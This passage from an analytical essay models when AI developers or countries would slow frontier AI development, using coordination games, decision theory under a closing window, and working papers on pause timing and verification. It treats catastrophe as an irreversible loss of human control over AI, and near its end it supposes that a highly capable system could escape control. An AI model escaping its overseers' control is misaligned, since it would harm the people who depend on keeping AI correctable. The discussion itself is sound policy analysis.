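If the slowdown holds, a developer that slowed early gets 1 − c and one that slowed late gets 1 − c − k, where k is the cost of delay. If it fails, a developer that slowed at either time loses c. A developer that never slows gets 0. In *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (Dasgupta 2001), an earlier version of the work, the new information in step 3 comes from the first stage, because each developer that waited gets its own slightly noisy reading of how many others slowed.

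Dasgupta proves that, as the noise vanishes, the option to wait reduces coordination failure as long as early action pays more than late action. In the notation here, that means k must be above 0. It must also be below 1 − c, or nobody would ever join late. The earlier version gives an exact formula, which in terms of resistance becomes

θ\* = 1 − c² / ((c + k)(1 − k))  (6)

This is higher than the one-shot value of 1 − c for every k between 0 and 1 − c.

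The formula comes from two decisions. In the first stage, a developer assigns probability q to the slowdown eventually holding. If it slows at once, its expected payoff is q − c. If it waits, it will know almost exactly whether the slowdown will hold and will join only if so, which makes its expected payoff q(1 − c − k). These payoffs are equal when q = c/(c + k). In the second stage, a developer slows if it thinks the chance of success is at least c/(1 − k).

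If c = 0.4 and k = 0.2, an early mover must be at least two-thirds sure of success, compared with 40% in the one-shot game, and a late mover must be at least half sure. At the critical resistance, the share of remaining developers that slows in each stage is one minus the probability required in that stage, by the same symmetry that gave θ\* = 1 − c in the one-shot game. So one-third of all developers slow early and half of the remaining two-thirds slow late, for a total of two-thirds. This raises the critical resistance from 0.6 to 0.67.

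Suppose the true resistance is 0.65 and the first signals have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the one-shot game, about 40% of developers slow and the attempt fails. About 40% also slow in the first stage of the two-stage game, but the others can still join them. To succeed, the slowdown needs another 25% of all developers, or about 42% of those that waited. A developer with no idea how many of the others will join sees a 58% chance that enough will. This is above the 50% it needs to join, so it joins, as does nearly everyone else that waited.

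If the true resistance is 0.7, only about 22% of developers slow early. The slowdown would then succeed only if 61% of those that waited joined, and a borderline developer puts the chance of that at only 39%. Almost none of them join, and the developers that slowed early each lose 0.4.

### How costly should delay be?

The next table keeps c at 0.4 and varies the cost of delay. The shares are those at the critical resistance.

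| Cost of delay (k) | Share slowing early | Share slowing late | Critical resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 51% | 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 43% | 24% | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 56% | 9% | 0.64 |

When delay costs almost nothing, nearly everyone waits for the second stage and effectively plays a one-shot game there. When it costs almost as much as a successful slowdown is worth, developers act in the first stage or never. The critical resistance approaches 0.6 in both cases. It is highest when the cost of delay, k, is (1 − c)/2, here 0.3, because a moderate cost leads many developers to act in the first stage without deterring the rest from acting in the second.

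More coordination isn't always better for the developers, because waiting also saves them from mistakes. In Dasgupta's numerical examples, a moderate penalty for delay gives the highest average payoff when the first signals are fairly accurate. When those signals are very noisy, the best penalty is as small as possible, since many developers would otherwise slow down early for nothing.

The benefit also depends on developers choosing when to decide. Suppose an agreement assigned half of them to decide in the first stage and half in the second. With c = 0.4 and k = 0.2, the critical resistance would be 0.55, which is lower than if they all decided at once. A doubtful developer assigned to the first stage would continue and have no second chance to join. When developers choose for themselves, the confident ones join first and the doubtful ones can still join later.

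Larson (2016), in *Strategic Delay in Global Games*, is more optimistic about delay when players lose little by waiting. Without the option to wait, players in a global game reach the efficient outcome only if it is also risk-dominant. Larson shows that when the loss from waiting is not too large, uncertainty about the others can encourage waiting in a way that makes efficient investment happen whenever it is "worth waiting for". In Dasgupta's limit, by contrast, the gain from the option disappears as the loss from waiting approaches zero. Both find that the option can help, but their results give conflicting advice to anyone who could change how much players lose by waiting.

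### What late movers can see

In Dasgupta's model, late movers learn as much from a small early slowdown as from a large one. The earlier version of the model transforms the share of developers who move early before adding noise, so late movers can detect even very small differences in a tiny share. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable and also removes one of the main dangers of waiting, that too few developers move early for the others to learn anything.

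In other models too, the effect of waiting comes mostly from learning. *Learning and Strategic Delay in a Dynamic Coordination Game* (Qi, 2022) studies a version with any number of periods, in which the payoff rises steadily with the number of players that act. Observing earlier action makes successful coordination more likely. If players learn nothing while waiting, they coordinate exactly as well as they would in the one-shot game, so the option to wait has no effect by itself.

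In *Delay and Learning in Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Chamley and Zhou (2022), developers that wait see only whether the share that moved early reached some level γ, so they cannot tell a small early move from none. Late payoffs, whether gains or losses, are δ times early ones, so when δ is close to 1, waiting changes payoffs little. If the early share falls short of γ, all the developers that waited stay out.

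Suppose c is 0.4 and an early slowdown becomes visible once 20% of developers have joined. If δ is 0.95, only developers that are at least 86% sure of success slow early. The slowdown then holds only if θ is at most (1 − c)(1 − δ(1 − γ)), which is about 0.14. By the time 20% have slowed and the others can see it, the slowdown already has enough support to succeed, so the late movers contribute nothing to its success. In more difficult cases, where their help would matter, they see no reason to join.

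With the same numbers and δ at 0.6, the critical resistance is about 0.82. Waiting now reduces the payoff enough that many developers go early, and others can see their move while the slowdown still needs more participants. The option to wait hinders coordination if δ is above 0.83 and helps if it is below. However, Chamley and Zhou find that the case where it helps has no stable equilibrium in threshold strategies when developers' private signals differ very little.

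If everyone instead sees exactly how many players moved early, there can be more than one equilibrium. In the many-player limit of *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026), players work out θ from the early share, and all those that waited then join whenever full participation would be worthwhile. But once θ is known, staying out can often be an equilibrium too, as in the game with full knowledge. Qi likewise finds that several equilibria can arise when players learn from a public report of earlier actions instead of private readings. Dasgupta's model, where the readings are private, has only one equilibrium in threshold strategies if the noise is small enough.

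### When early and late slowdowns add up

Late movers may not need to see early action if they have enough time. *Efficient Dynamic Coordination with Individual Learning* (Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart, 2007) studies two players who can each act once, in any of T rounds. Both receive a new private signal in every round, but neither sees what the other has done. Action is irreversible, and payoffs shrink with each round of delay. When neither acting nor staying out is clearly best, the project succeeds if both players have acted by the end, even in different rounds.

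If actions taken in different rounds add up and the game has enough rounds, both players almost certainly act whenever joint action would succeed. As the signals become precise, they do so even in the first round. If both have to act in the same round, however, and each needs more than a one-half chance of success to act, coordination fails as in the one-shot game, even when the project would benefit both players.

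The proof relies on brief moments of confidence, which are enough to make a developer slow permanently because it can't reverse a slowdown. Suppose a developer always slows once it is 90% sure that conditions are at least as favourable as some level. If conditions are exactly at that level, it has a 10% chance of being that confident in any one round. But its estimate changes as new signals arrive, and over 22 nearly independent estimates, the chance that it is confident at least once is about 90%.

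Each developer knows this about the other, so at the level in question it can count on its rival to slow eventually, even if it can't say when. That makes slowing worthwhile in slightly less favourable conditions too. The same reasoning then applies to those conditions, and so on until it covers every case in which a joint slowdown could work. In the one-shot game, both developers must be confident at the same moment and each must be confident that the other is, which is much harder to achieve.

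Two estimates are nearly independent only if the developer learns far more between them than it knew at the first. Even if a tenfold increase in precision between estimates is enough, 22 estimates would require errors to shrink by a factor of about 30 billion. A developer that acts when it is 70% sure needs only seven estimates for a chance above 90%, but its errors must still become a thousand times smaller. Two AI companies with a few rounds of internal measurements are far from this limit, so the theorem is better evidence that separate actions can help than that time alone will solve the problem.

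A more patient developer must be surer that a slowdown will succeed before the proof guarantees that it will slow. Suppose a successful slowdown gains a developer 0.4 and a failed one loses it 0.6. If the developer values a payoff in the next round at 25% of the same payoff now, it will always slow once it is 70% sure of success. If it values the next round at 75%, the proof doesn't guarantee that it will slow until it is 90% sure. The result holds for any fixed level of patience, as long as developers still prefer a payoff now to the same payoff later, but the game may need to be much longer when they are more patient.

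### Who can hold out longer

In the models so far, an early mover gets the full benefit of a successful slowdown, however late the others join. *The effect of options on coordination* (Araujo and Guimaraes, 2011) drops this assumption. A player incurs a cost c by acting, and receives a benefit b only if another player acts later. Players discount by a factor β each period, so a benefit b received next period is worth βb now.

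A player that postpones its decision has a probability p₀ of still having the choice in the next period. A player that has already acted, but that nobody has followed, has a probability p₁ of still being able to benefit in the next period. For an AI developer, p₀ would be the chance that it can still slow down later, and p₁ the chance that a slowdown it has already begun keeps its value until someone joins.

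There are no private signals in this model. Everyone sees a state of the world that drifts at random and could eventually reach extremes at which acting, or not acting, is plainly best. That possibility is enough to leave a unique outcome, in which players act if

λ > c / (βb)  (7)

The number λ measures how much the timing favours coordination. When p₀ equals p₁, λ is one half, and players choose as they would in the one-shot game if each thought the other equally likely to act or not. With c = 0.4, b = 1 and β = 0.9, the right side of (7) is about 0.44, which is below one half, so they act.

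A higher p₀ lowers λ, and a higher p₁ raises it under the usual bell-shaped or uniform shocks. The ability to postpone one's own action therefore harms coordination, while the ability to hold out for others helps. If p₀ is slightly higher than p₁, λ could fall below 0.44 and the players in the example would stop acting, even though the cost and benefit of acting stayed the same.

As players become very patient (β approaches 1), λ falls without limit if those that postpone never lose the choice but those that act may lose the benefit, so nobody acts unless the state makes acting plainly best. A player loses almost nothing by waiting for a safer moment, and it knows that the others will wait too, which makes acting now even riskier. In a later version of the paper, Araujo and Guimaraes conclude that very patient players may get arbitrarily low payoffs even where coordination would bring arbitrarily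 large returns. If instead early movers can hold out indefinitely but those that postpone may lose their chance, very patient players act unless acting is plainly worst.

Araujo and Guimaraes interpret p₀ as a lack of competition. A company that could lose its place to a better entrant can't put off an investment forever, so competition lowers p₀ and helps coordination. Competition could have the opposite effect in an AI race, because the first company it hurts may be the one that slowed and lost its customers before any others joined it. That would lower p₁ instead of p₀.

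### When everyone wants to act at the same time

Developers could gain more from slowing down if their slowdowns overlap, so each may want to start when the others do. Heidhues and Melissas (2003), in *Equilibria in a Dynamic Global Game*, study such incentives in the adoption of new technology, where users benefit from other users. They call it a cohort effect when players gain more from others that act in the same period than from those that act in a different one.

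Suppose two AI developers each agree to slow down for six months, starting in either January or April. Their slowdowns overlap for six months if they choose the same start date, but for only three if they choose different ones. Each developer therefore has good reason to start when it expects its rival to start. An expectation of either date can be self-fulfilling, even if both developers have exactly the same information about the race.

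Now suppose that every slowdown ends on 30 June. A developer that starts in April overlaps with its rival for three months, whichever start date the rival chose. Late starters no longer gain more from one another than from early starters, which removes what Heidhues and Melissas call the late mover cohort effect. They prove that the outcome is then unique. When the effect is present, some players may act late only if they expect others to, so several equilibria exist for some values of the costs and benefits.

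The proof requires that when others move from not acting to acting late, or from acting late to acting early, each player finds it at least as attractive as before to do the same. A late-mover cohort effect breaks this condition. When more rivals slow in April, starting in April becomes more attractive and starting in January may become less so, even though more developers are slowing overall.

In another of their examples, players pledge to adopt a technology before it becomes available and all start using it on the same day, so neither early nor late pledges have a cohort effect. The equivalent for AI would be pledges to slow down that companies could sign at different times but that all took effect on one date.

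### Which assumptions fit AI developers?

The models mostly answer different questions, so their results can all be correct. The table sets their main assumptions side by side.

| Assumption | Waiting helps when | Waiting hurts, or leaves several outcomes, when |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting late | Dasgupta: late action pays less than early action but is still worthwhile. Larson: delay is not too costly. | Chamley and Zhou: delay is cheap and small early moves are invisible. |
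| Adding up over time | Dasgupta and colleagues: actions in different rounds count together and the game is long. | Heidhues and Melissas: late movers gain most from other late movers. |
| Seeing earlier action | Dasgupta: late movers privately read even a small early share with little error. | Qi: everyone sees the same report, so several equilibria can return. |
| Patience | Araujo and Guimaraes: patient early movers can hold out for others. | Araujo and Guimaraes: patient players can postpone safely but may lose out by acting early. |

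For AI developers, the penalty for acting late is the most doubtful of these assumptions. In Dasgupta's model, a developer that joins late gets less than one that joined early, which is why anyone goes first. The main harm from delaying an AI slowdown would be that the race continues in the meantime, which hurts early and late movers alike. That harm is a reason for society to hurry, but not for any single developer to move before its rivals.

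A developer that slows early may also lose customers and staff while its rivals are still deciding. In the example with c = 0.4 and k = 0.2, suppose that every developer that slows in the first stage loses a further amount e for this reason. A developer will then go first only if it puts the probability of success at (c + e)/(c + k) or higher. If e is 0.08, the critical resistance falls back to 0.6, the same as if all developers decided together and nobody slowed alone, so a fairly small penalty for slowing early can cancel the whole benefit of the option to wait. If e is 0.2, nobody goes first and the critical resistance is 0.5.

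This penalty probably matters more for a small company than for the leader. A developer with a large lead and ample funds could slow for some months and still be near the frontier when others joined. Slowing alone even briefly could ruin a company that depends on its next model to raise money. But either company could postpone a slowdown without much immediate damage. This combination of a high p₀ and a low p₁ does the most harm in Araujo and Guimaraes' model.

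The assumption that slowdowns add up only partly holds for AI. Developers must slow down at the same time, so an early slowdown counts only while it is still in force. If the first of three companies resumes before the third joins, the three never all slow down at the same time. Dasgupta and his co-authors rule this out by assuming that action is irreversible. AI companies can restart training whenever they like, so their slowdowns need a different model.

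Some kinds of slowdown are more visible than others. If a company publicly delays a model, every rival knows within hours, and because only four or five companies are at the frontier, even one announcement means that a large share of them has moved early. A company that quietly moves computing power from training to safety work may look no different from outside. A public delay avoids the invisible early moves of Chamley and Zhou's model but creates the common information that can bring back multiple equilibria. Rivals may also doubt that an announced slowdown is real, which would make it barely more visible than a quiet one.

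Because there are few AI companies, a large one could also move early to persuade others, or hold back to make a particular rival go first. The players in most of these models are too small to do either. *Coordination via delay* (Brandenburger, Jin and Zhou, 2022) uses theory and experiments to study games in which players can lock in the safe choice at once, so a player who waits signals an intention to cooperate. An AI company that keeps training gives no such signal, because it would do the same if it never meant to slow.

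Companies could reduce the penalty for going first by signing pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed. A developer that signed early would lose little while it waited, and a common starting date would remove the incentive to guess when others will begin. In the example, this would bring e close to zero. The pledges would also make holding out easy, since a company that has only signed has not yet given anything up. But nobody would slow down until the last necessary signature arrived, which could be after the window had closed.

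## When does waiting for better evidence make a slowdown too late?

Waiting for better evidence carries the risk that the window will close first, even for a decision-maker that has no rivals to guess about.

### One decision-maker and a closing window

Suppose a single authority controls the pace of all frontier development. It assigns probability p to acceleration being real, meaning that AI research done by AI will soon make progress dangerously fast. If acceleration is real, slowing in time avoids a loss L, after subtracting the harm the slowdown itself does. If it isn't, the slowdown is a false alarm and does harm C.

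If the authority slows now, its expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it waits until it knows the answer, it never pays for a false alarm. But there is a chance q that the window closes during the wait, and if acceleration is real the authority then loses L. Its expected loss from waiting is pqL, so waiting pays only if

q < (1 − p)C / (pL)  (8)

With p = 0.3, L = 10 and C = 1, the right side is 0.7/3, or about 23%. The authority can wait a little over five months if the window has a 5% chance of closing each month, and about two and a half months if the chance is 10%.

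The next table keeps C at 1 and gives the largest q at which waiting still pays.

| Probability that acceleration is real | Loss of 10 | Loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 30% | 23% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 70% | 4.3% | 0.9% |

Alarming but inconclusive evidence therefore reduces how long the authority should be willing to wait. A report that raises p from 30% to 50% cuts the limit from 23% to 10%, so the authority may have to slow down before it gets conclusive evidence. If p is below about 9% and the loss is 10, it should wait even if the window is certain to close, because slowing down would do more harm than good on average.

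Evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose waiting produces a test that detects real acceleration 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. The limit on q then falls from 23% to about 12%. If the test would miss more than 21% of real cases, waiting for it isn't worthwhile even if the window is certain to stay open.

The loss from a false alarm also depends on how easily a slowdown can end. If the authority could slow down while it investigates and then resume, with a total loss of 0.2 instead of 1, the limit would fall to about 5%. This works only if evidence keeps arriving during the slowdown, and some evidence may come only from building and using more capable models.

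### Rivals that reach their cutoffs at different dates

No single authority controls frontier AI development. Each developer acts on its own evidence, and a joint slowdown begins only when enough of them have passed their cutoffs for slowing down. The wait therefore lasts until the last developer needed is convinced, however early the others are.

Suppose three developers track the strength of the evidence, which rises from zero by one point a month, and each slows when its own reading reaches 10. One developer's readings are two points too high, another's are accurate, and the third's are three points too low, so they slow in months 8, 10 and 13. If the slowdown requires all three to join by month 12, they miss the deadline, even though the evidence reached 10 in month 10. To meet it, they would each have to slow at a reading of 9.

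A wider spread of dates generally leaves less time for useful waiting. If four developers' dates vary independently around a common average with a standard deviation of three months, the last developer reaches its cutoff about 3.1 months after the average date. With the numbers above and a 5% monthly chance of closure, inequality (8) allows roughly five months, so if all four are needed, the average developer must be convinced within about two months. If three are enough, the average developer has about four months, because the third developer typically reaches its cutoff less than a month after the average date.

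The risk of being late can also keep developers that are already convinced from slowing down. In the regime change game with c = 0.4, a developer slows only if it thinks the chance of success is at least 40%. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that enough rivals will eventually join and, if they do, a 60% chance that they will join before the window closes. It then gives the slowdown a 36% chance of success and keeps racing. Without the closing window, its estimate would be 60% and it would slow down.

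### Why a month costs more later

A constant monthly chance of closure describes accelerating progress poorly. Li Gan's working paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026) builds a scenario that runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He takes its main targets from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

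Two things speed up research in the scenario. Computing power doubles every six months, and the strongest models at the end make research ten times as fast as those at the start, for the same computing power. Research speed therefore rises 28-fold over the period. The equations of the scenario give these durations for each quarter of the capability scale:

| Part of the capability scale | Time at full speed |
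|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 months |
| Second quarter | 4.1 months |
| Third quarter | 1.9 months |
| Last quarter | 1.0 month |

The second half takes about 3 of the 18 months. It contains three quarters of the risk, because Gan assumes that risk rises steeply with capability.

Inequality (8) can be applied to this curve. Suppose the window closes at some unknown level of capability and that every level not yet reached is equally likely. With the limit at 23%, the longest wait that still pays shrinks as follows:

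| Month | Share of the capability scale covered | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.6 months |
| 6 | 10% | 6.3 months |
| 9 | 18% | 4.4 months |
| 12 | 29% | 2.6 months |
| 15 | 49% | 1.1 months |

A three-month evaluation is therefore worth waiting for in month 9 but not in month 12, even though the authority is no more worried and the evaluation is just as good.

When progress accelerates, the same difference between rivals' cutoffs spans less time later on, but the window is more likely to close during it because less of the capability scale remains. Developers with cutoffs at 10% and 30% of the scale would reach them about six months apart, compared with about two months for cutoffs at 40% and 60%. If the window is still open at the first cutoff, the chance that it closes before the second is 22% in the early case and 33% in the late one.

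These dates are not forecasts. Gan calls the scenario's magnitudes judgments, not estimates, and its shape follows from assumptions about computing power and self-improvement that he chose for illustration. When he tries a slower period of 36 months, all but one of his main comparisons keep the same direction. The qualitative point depends only on progress speeding up. Capability then grows by more each month, so a fixed schedule of quarterly reviews becomes riskier.

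### What "no disaster so far" can show

A decision-maker that waits will usually see nothing go wrong for a while. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show when that should reassure it. In their model a new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a known and constant hazard rate r. The probability of a coming disaster, after t months without one, is

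p(t) = p e^(−rt) / (p e^(−rt) + 1 − p)  (9)

where p is the initial probability. If p is 30% and r is 10% a month, a quiet year lowers the probability to 11%, and a second one lowers it to 4%. No news is good news in this model because a dangerous technology would probably have shown itself by now.

The inference depends on the assumption that the danger was as likely to appear last month as it is to appear next month. If the danger begins only above some unknown level of capability, a quiet year shows only that developers haven't reached that level. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a dangerous level lies on Gan's capability scale, with every position equally likely, and that crossing it causes a disaster at once. The next table shows the full-speed path, assuming no disaster has happened so far.

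| Month | Probability that a dangerous level lies ahead | Chance of crossing it in the next three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 28% | 2.4% |
| 12 | 23% | 6.5% |
| 15 | 18% | 18% |

The clean record over these 15 months cuts the probability that the technology is dangerous from 30% to 18%, but the risk over the next three months rises 14-fold in the same period. An authority that looked only at the falling probability would relax just as the near-term risk became serious.

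Survival is even weaker evidence of safety in Gan's scenario, because the scenario assumes the hazard at each level of capability is known. The chance of catastrophe during the first 12 months at full speed is about 15%. If those months pass safely, the chance over the remaining six is still about 71%, only slightly below the original 75% for all 18 months.

Even at a fixed level of capability, a short record without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. If the hazard rate were 25% a month, a full year would pass without a disaster about one time in twenty. A pause lengthens the record for existing models, which can rule out high hazard rates for them, but it doesn't test the next model. And when the disaster is irreversible, every decision made before it rests on a clean record, whether the danger is near or far.

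### Does waiting produce the evidence?

Equation (9) also assumes that the danger becomes clear with time alone, but evidence of acceleration and harm may depend on what developers do while they wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner decides how many sectors of the economy should adopt the new technology. Some sectors can't give it up after a disaster, so the planner begins with the least harmful uses and adds others as it grows more confident. Optimal adoption is typically slow at first and speeds up only once a disaster has become unlikely. Private firms that bear only part of the harm adopt too quickly.

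In this model, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly when the damage from a disaster is large and grows with the technology's power. If a permanent loss grows at rate g and is discounted at rate ρ, its present value is the first year's loss divided by ρ − g. At a discount rate of 5%, raising growth from 2% to 4% a year increases that value from 33 to 100 times the first year's loss. The benefits of adoption also grow, but a short delay gives up only a small part of them, while the damage from a disaster could be permanent.

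Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the case for delay depends on whether regulators can discover harms without putting AI to use, which he calls lab learning. In his two-period model, harms show up only through use. If AI is harmful, the chance of seeing this in the first period equals the rate of adoption. With a 30% initial probability of harm, a first period in which no harm is seen lowers that probability only to 28% at 10% adoption, but to 4% at 90% adoption.

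Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, the harm would be 4 per period, and the next period counts 90% as much as the current one. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is at most 25%. If adoption is fully reversible, the information it brings raises this limit to about 39%, so even a planner that expects a loss in the first period should adopt quickly to find out whether the harm is real. If adoption can't be reversed, full adoption in the first period is best only if the probability of harm is at most about 15%.

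Developers can study some risks in existing models without training stronger ones, and for those risks a slowdown gives them time to learn, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. But a company measures how much AI speeds up its research by using AI in that research, and it learns what the next model can do by building it, so a complete halt would cut off some of this evidence. The case for continuing in order to learn then depends on being able to reverse course, and Gans' result for reversible adoption doesn't apply to a loss of control or to a capability that rivals have already copied.

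Neither model includes a time after which it is too late to slow down. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can keep the old technology in use indefinitely, and no rival adopts the new one in the meantime.

### The value of a month of pause

Besides allowing time to watch, a pause in Gan's model gives safety research more time to build knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later AI model. But existing AI models stay in use during the pause, so part of the risk, which Gan calls the state hazard, continues. The other part, the step hazard, is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, and it stops while development is paused.

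The value of a short pause, per month, is

value = m × (hazard still ahead) − (hazard of standing still)  (10)

where m is the proportion of all later hazard that a month of safety research removes. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to a total of about 1.39. At the start of Gan's scenario, m is about 0.086 and the state hazard is only 0.002 a month. A month of pause saves 0.117 of hazard. By month 15.9 the current models have become so dangerous, and so little of the path remains to protect, that the value falls below zero. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety work during the pause, the value stays positive until month 16.7.

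With this setup, learning first is best. A 12-month pause at the start, with that transfer of computing power, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Gan then weakens two assumptions, allowing safety research to become more productive as models improve and knowledge gained on early models to lose its value for later ones.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, relative to the start | Knowledge that survives to the final models | Best month to start the pause | Risk after pausing at once | Risk after pausing at the best date |
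|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting noticeably improves the outcome only when both changes apply, and even then by only about three percentage points. A pause planned for month 9.2 also has to begin on time. In the calculation, the company knows exactly where it is on the curve, whereas developers with noisy private signals do not.

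A legal limit on risk can move the start date of a pause earlier or later. Gan studies a regulator that caps the monthly hazard and allows no milestone to arrive more than 12 months late. With the technology in the table's last row and a cap of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy both rules. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge, and a later one starts after the hazard has already exceeded the cap. Under the stricter cap in his main scenario, about 0.05 a month, no start date works for this kind of pause.

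Meeting the stricter cap requires safety research to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of about 57. Even with all computing power devoted to safety research, this takes at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the two rules leave 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no schedule meets both rules. The regulator's window is then closed from the start, before any alarming evidence could arrive.

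### A response window that shrinks during a pause

Rivals can also run out of time after agreeing to stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, November 2026), another working paper, models a pause between two countries. Each must be able to detect a secret advance by the other and restart before it is too late. Gan calls the time available for this the response window.

In the example, the follower is six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. During the pause, neither country's capabilities change, but computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap has not changed.

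The minimum window length follows from four chosen payoffs and a monitoring cost. Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a race, 3.2 from advancing unanswered, and 0.6 from standing still while the other advances. If inspectors find a secret advance in time, both countries return to the race. A country considering a secret advance therefore compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble that yields 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if it is not. It complies if the chance of discovery within the window is at least 32%.

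Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. At the assumed cost, spending 1.5 funds inspections that would uncover an advance about once every 18 months on average. These inspections need 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of discovery, so the agreement can hold only while catch-up time is at least that long. Catch-up time drops below 6.89 months after month 18.9.

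| Assumptions | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.89 months | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |

Each row changes one thing from the baseline, so the gains from safety research and cheaper monitoring aren't combined. To get the 25.5-month figure, Gan applies a 32% cut in risk, taken from his simulation, to the 10% risk the game assumes under cooperation. The lower risk makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months marks the point at which the game stops applying. Only 4.2 months of the scheduled 36-month pause then remain, which is less time than the follower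 needs to catch up, so the leader would restart before the follower could overtake it.

The baseline also fixes the leader's response window at 12 months and assumes no delay in restarting. It treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. If the leader lost decisively only when the follower reached the end of the capability scale first, a secret advance by the follower would fail in this example, because the leader would still finish ahead. Rivals have less time when they are more equal. If the follower had as much research capacity as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the baseline monitoring cost.

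A pause can also come too early to be enforceable. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of his 75% scenario, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a secret advance, so the leader's threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. These dates, like those in the table, follow from payoffs assumed in a working paper. Gan describes them as conditional boundaries, and they are of little use for predicting how long a treaty would last.

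If computing power keeps growing during a pause, countries that pause to gather evidence have less time to react to cheating with each month they spend on it. This mechanism is more robust than the dates. An agreement that also limited new chips and data centres would slow the loss of reaction time.

### The case for slowing later

People who would slow AI development later may still think the danger is serious. Many of them expect only one real chance to pause and want to use it when it does the most good.

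Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the fullest version of the argument from research productivity. Until an AI with general human-level abilities exists, safety researchers have to guess which system they will need to make safe. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He therefore expects very fast safety progress for weeks to months, fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach that capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

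In his models, greater danger doesn't always call for a longer delay. The best delay is longest when safety progresses at an intermediate pace, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and achieves little if it is very slow.

Evidence should decide how long the pause lasts. In one version of the model, the initial risk of catastrophe is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. The developer runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10% risk is 4.5 times as likely to pass a test as one with an 80% risk, but only 1.125 times as likely as one with a 20% risk. Such tests can expose a terrible system but barely distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. They still improve the outcome, because the developer launches early after repeated passes and holds back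 after failures. Bostrom adds that testing has value only if decision-makers let the results change what they do.

His preference for short delays rests partly on counting only people alive today and leaving out future generations, whose interests could justify much longer delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence could extend the remaining lives of people alive today from 40 years to about 1,400. On those numbers alone, launching at once raises life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97%. In a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to dwell on the specific numbers.

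There is also a political argument for waiting. Few people oppose stopping a system that tests have shown to be dangerous, but many oppose stopping one because of a forecast. A pause that begins when a model crosses an agreed danger level requires nobody to give up anything today, so more companies and governments may accept it. In the regime change game, supporters of such a pause expect strong evidence to lower θ. They also fear that a weakly enforced pause now would push development into secret programmes and use up support that a serious pause would need later.

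The remaining argument for waiting is that a leading country that pauses now, while models are fairly weak, uses up the lead that would let it pause later, when models are dangerous. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, and estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Those who favour late pauses often add that chips would pile up during an early pause and make progress jump when it ended. In Gan's first paper, however, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if developers learn nothing from it, because the company then spends less time at each dangerous level. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8. This assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on how quickly developers make it, so the jump is still a concern if haste itself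 is dangerous.

### The case for slowing early

Advocates of an early slowdown answer that a late pause requires precise timing from institutions that have never shown it. International agreements take years to negotiate and more years to enter into force. If serious preparation begins only once the evidence is overwhelming, the agreement will come after the systems it was meant to stop have been built. These advocates would rather stop too soon, and accept that the alarm may prove false, than negotiate in the last few months.

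They also doubt that anyone will recognise the best moment. The danger may lie at a capability level that no test has identified, and the last safe model may look much like the one before it. A clean record up to that point will strengthen the position of those who want to continue. Growing commercial and military dependence on AI will also make stopping harder.

Pausing once a highly capable system exists is dangerous because the system could escape control, someone could steal it, or its owners could use it. Bostrom partly agrees, citing the spread of near-human-level AI, which could be used in weapons and political disruption, as a reason to keep a late pause short. In Gan's model, this danger makes the value of a pause negative after month 15.9, when the political case for one would be strongest.

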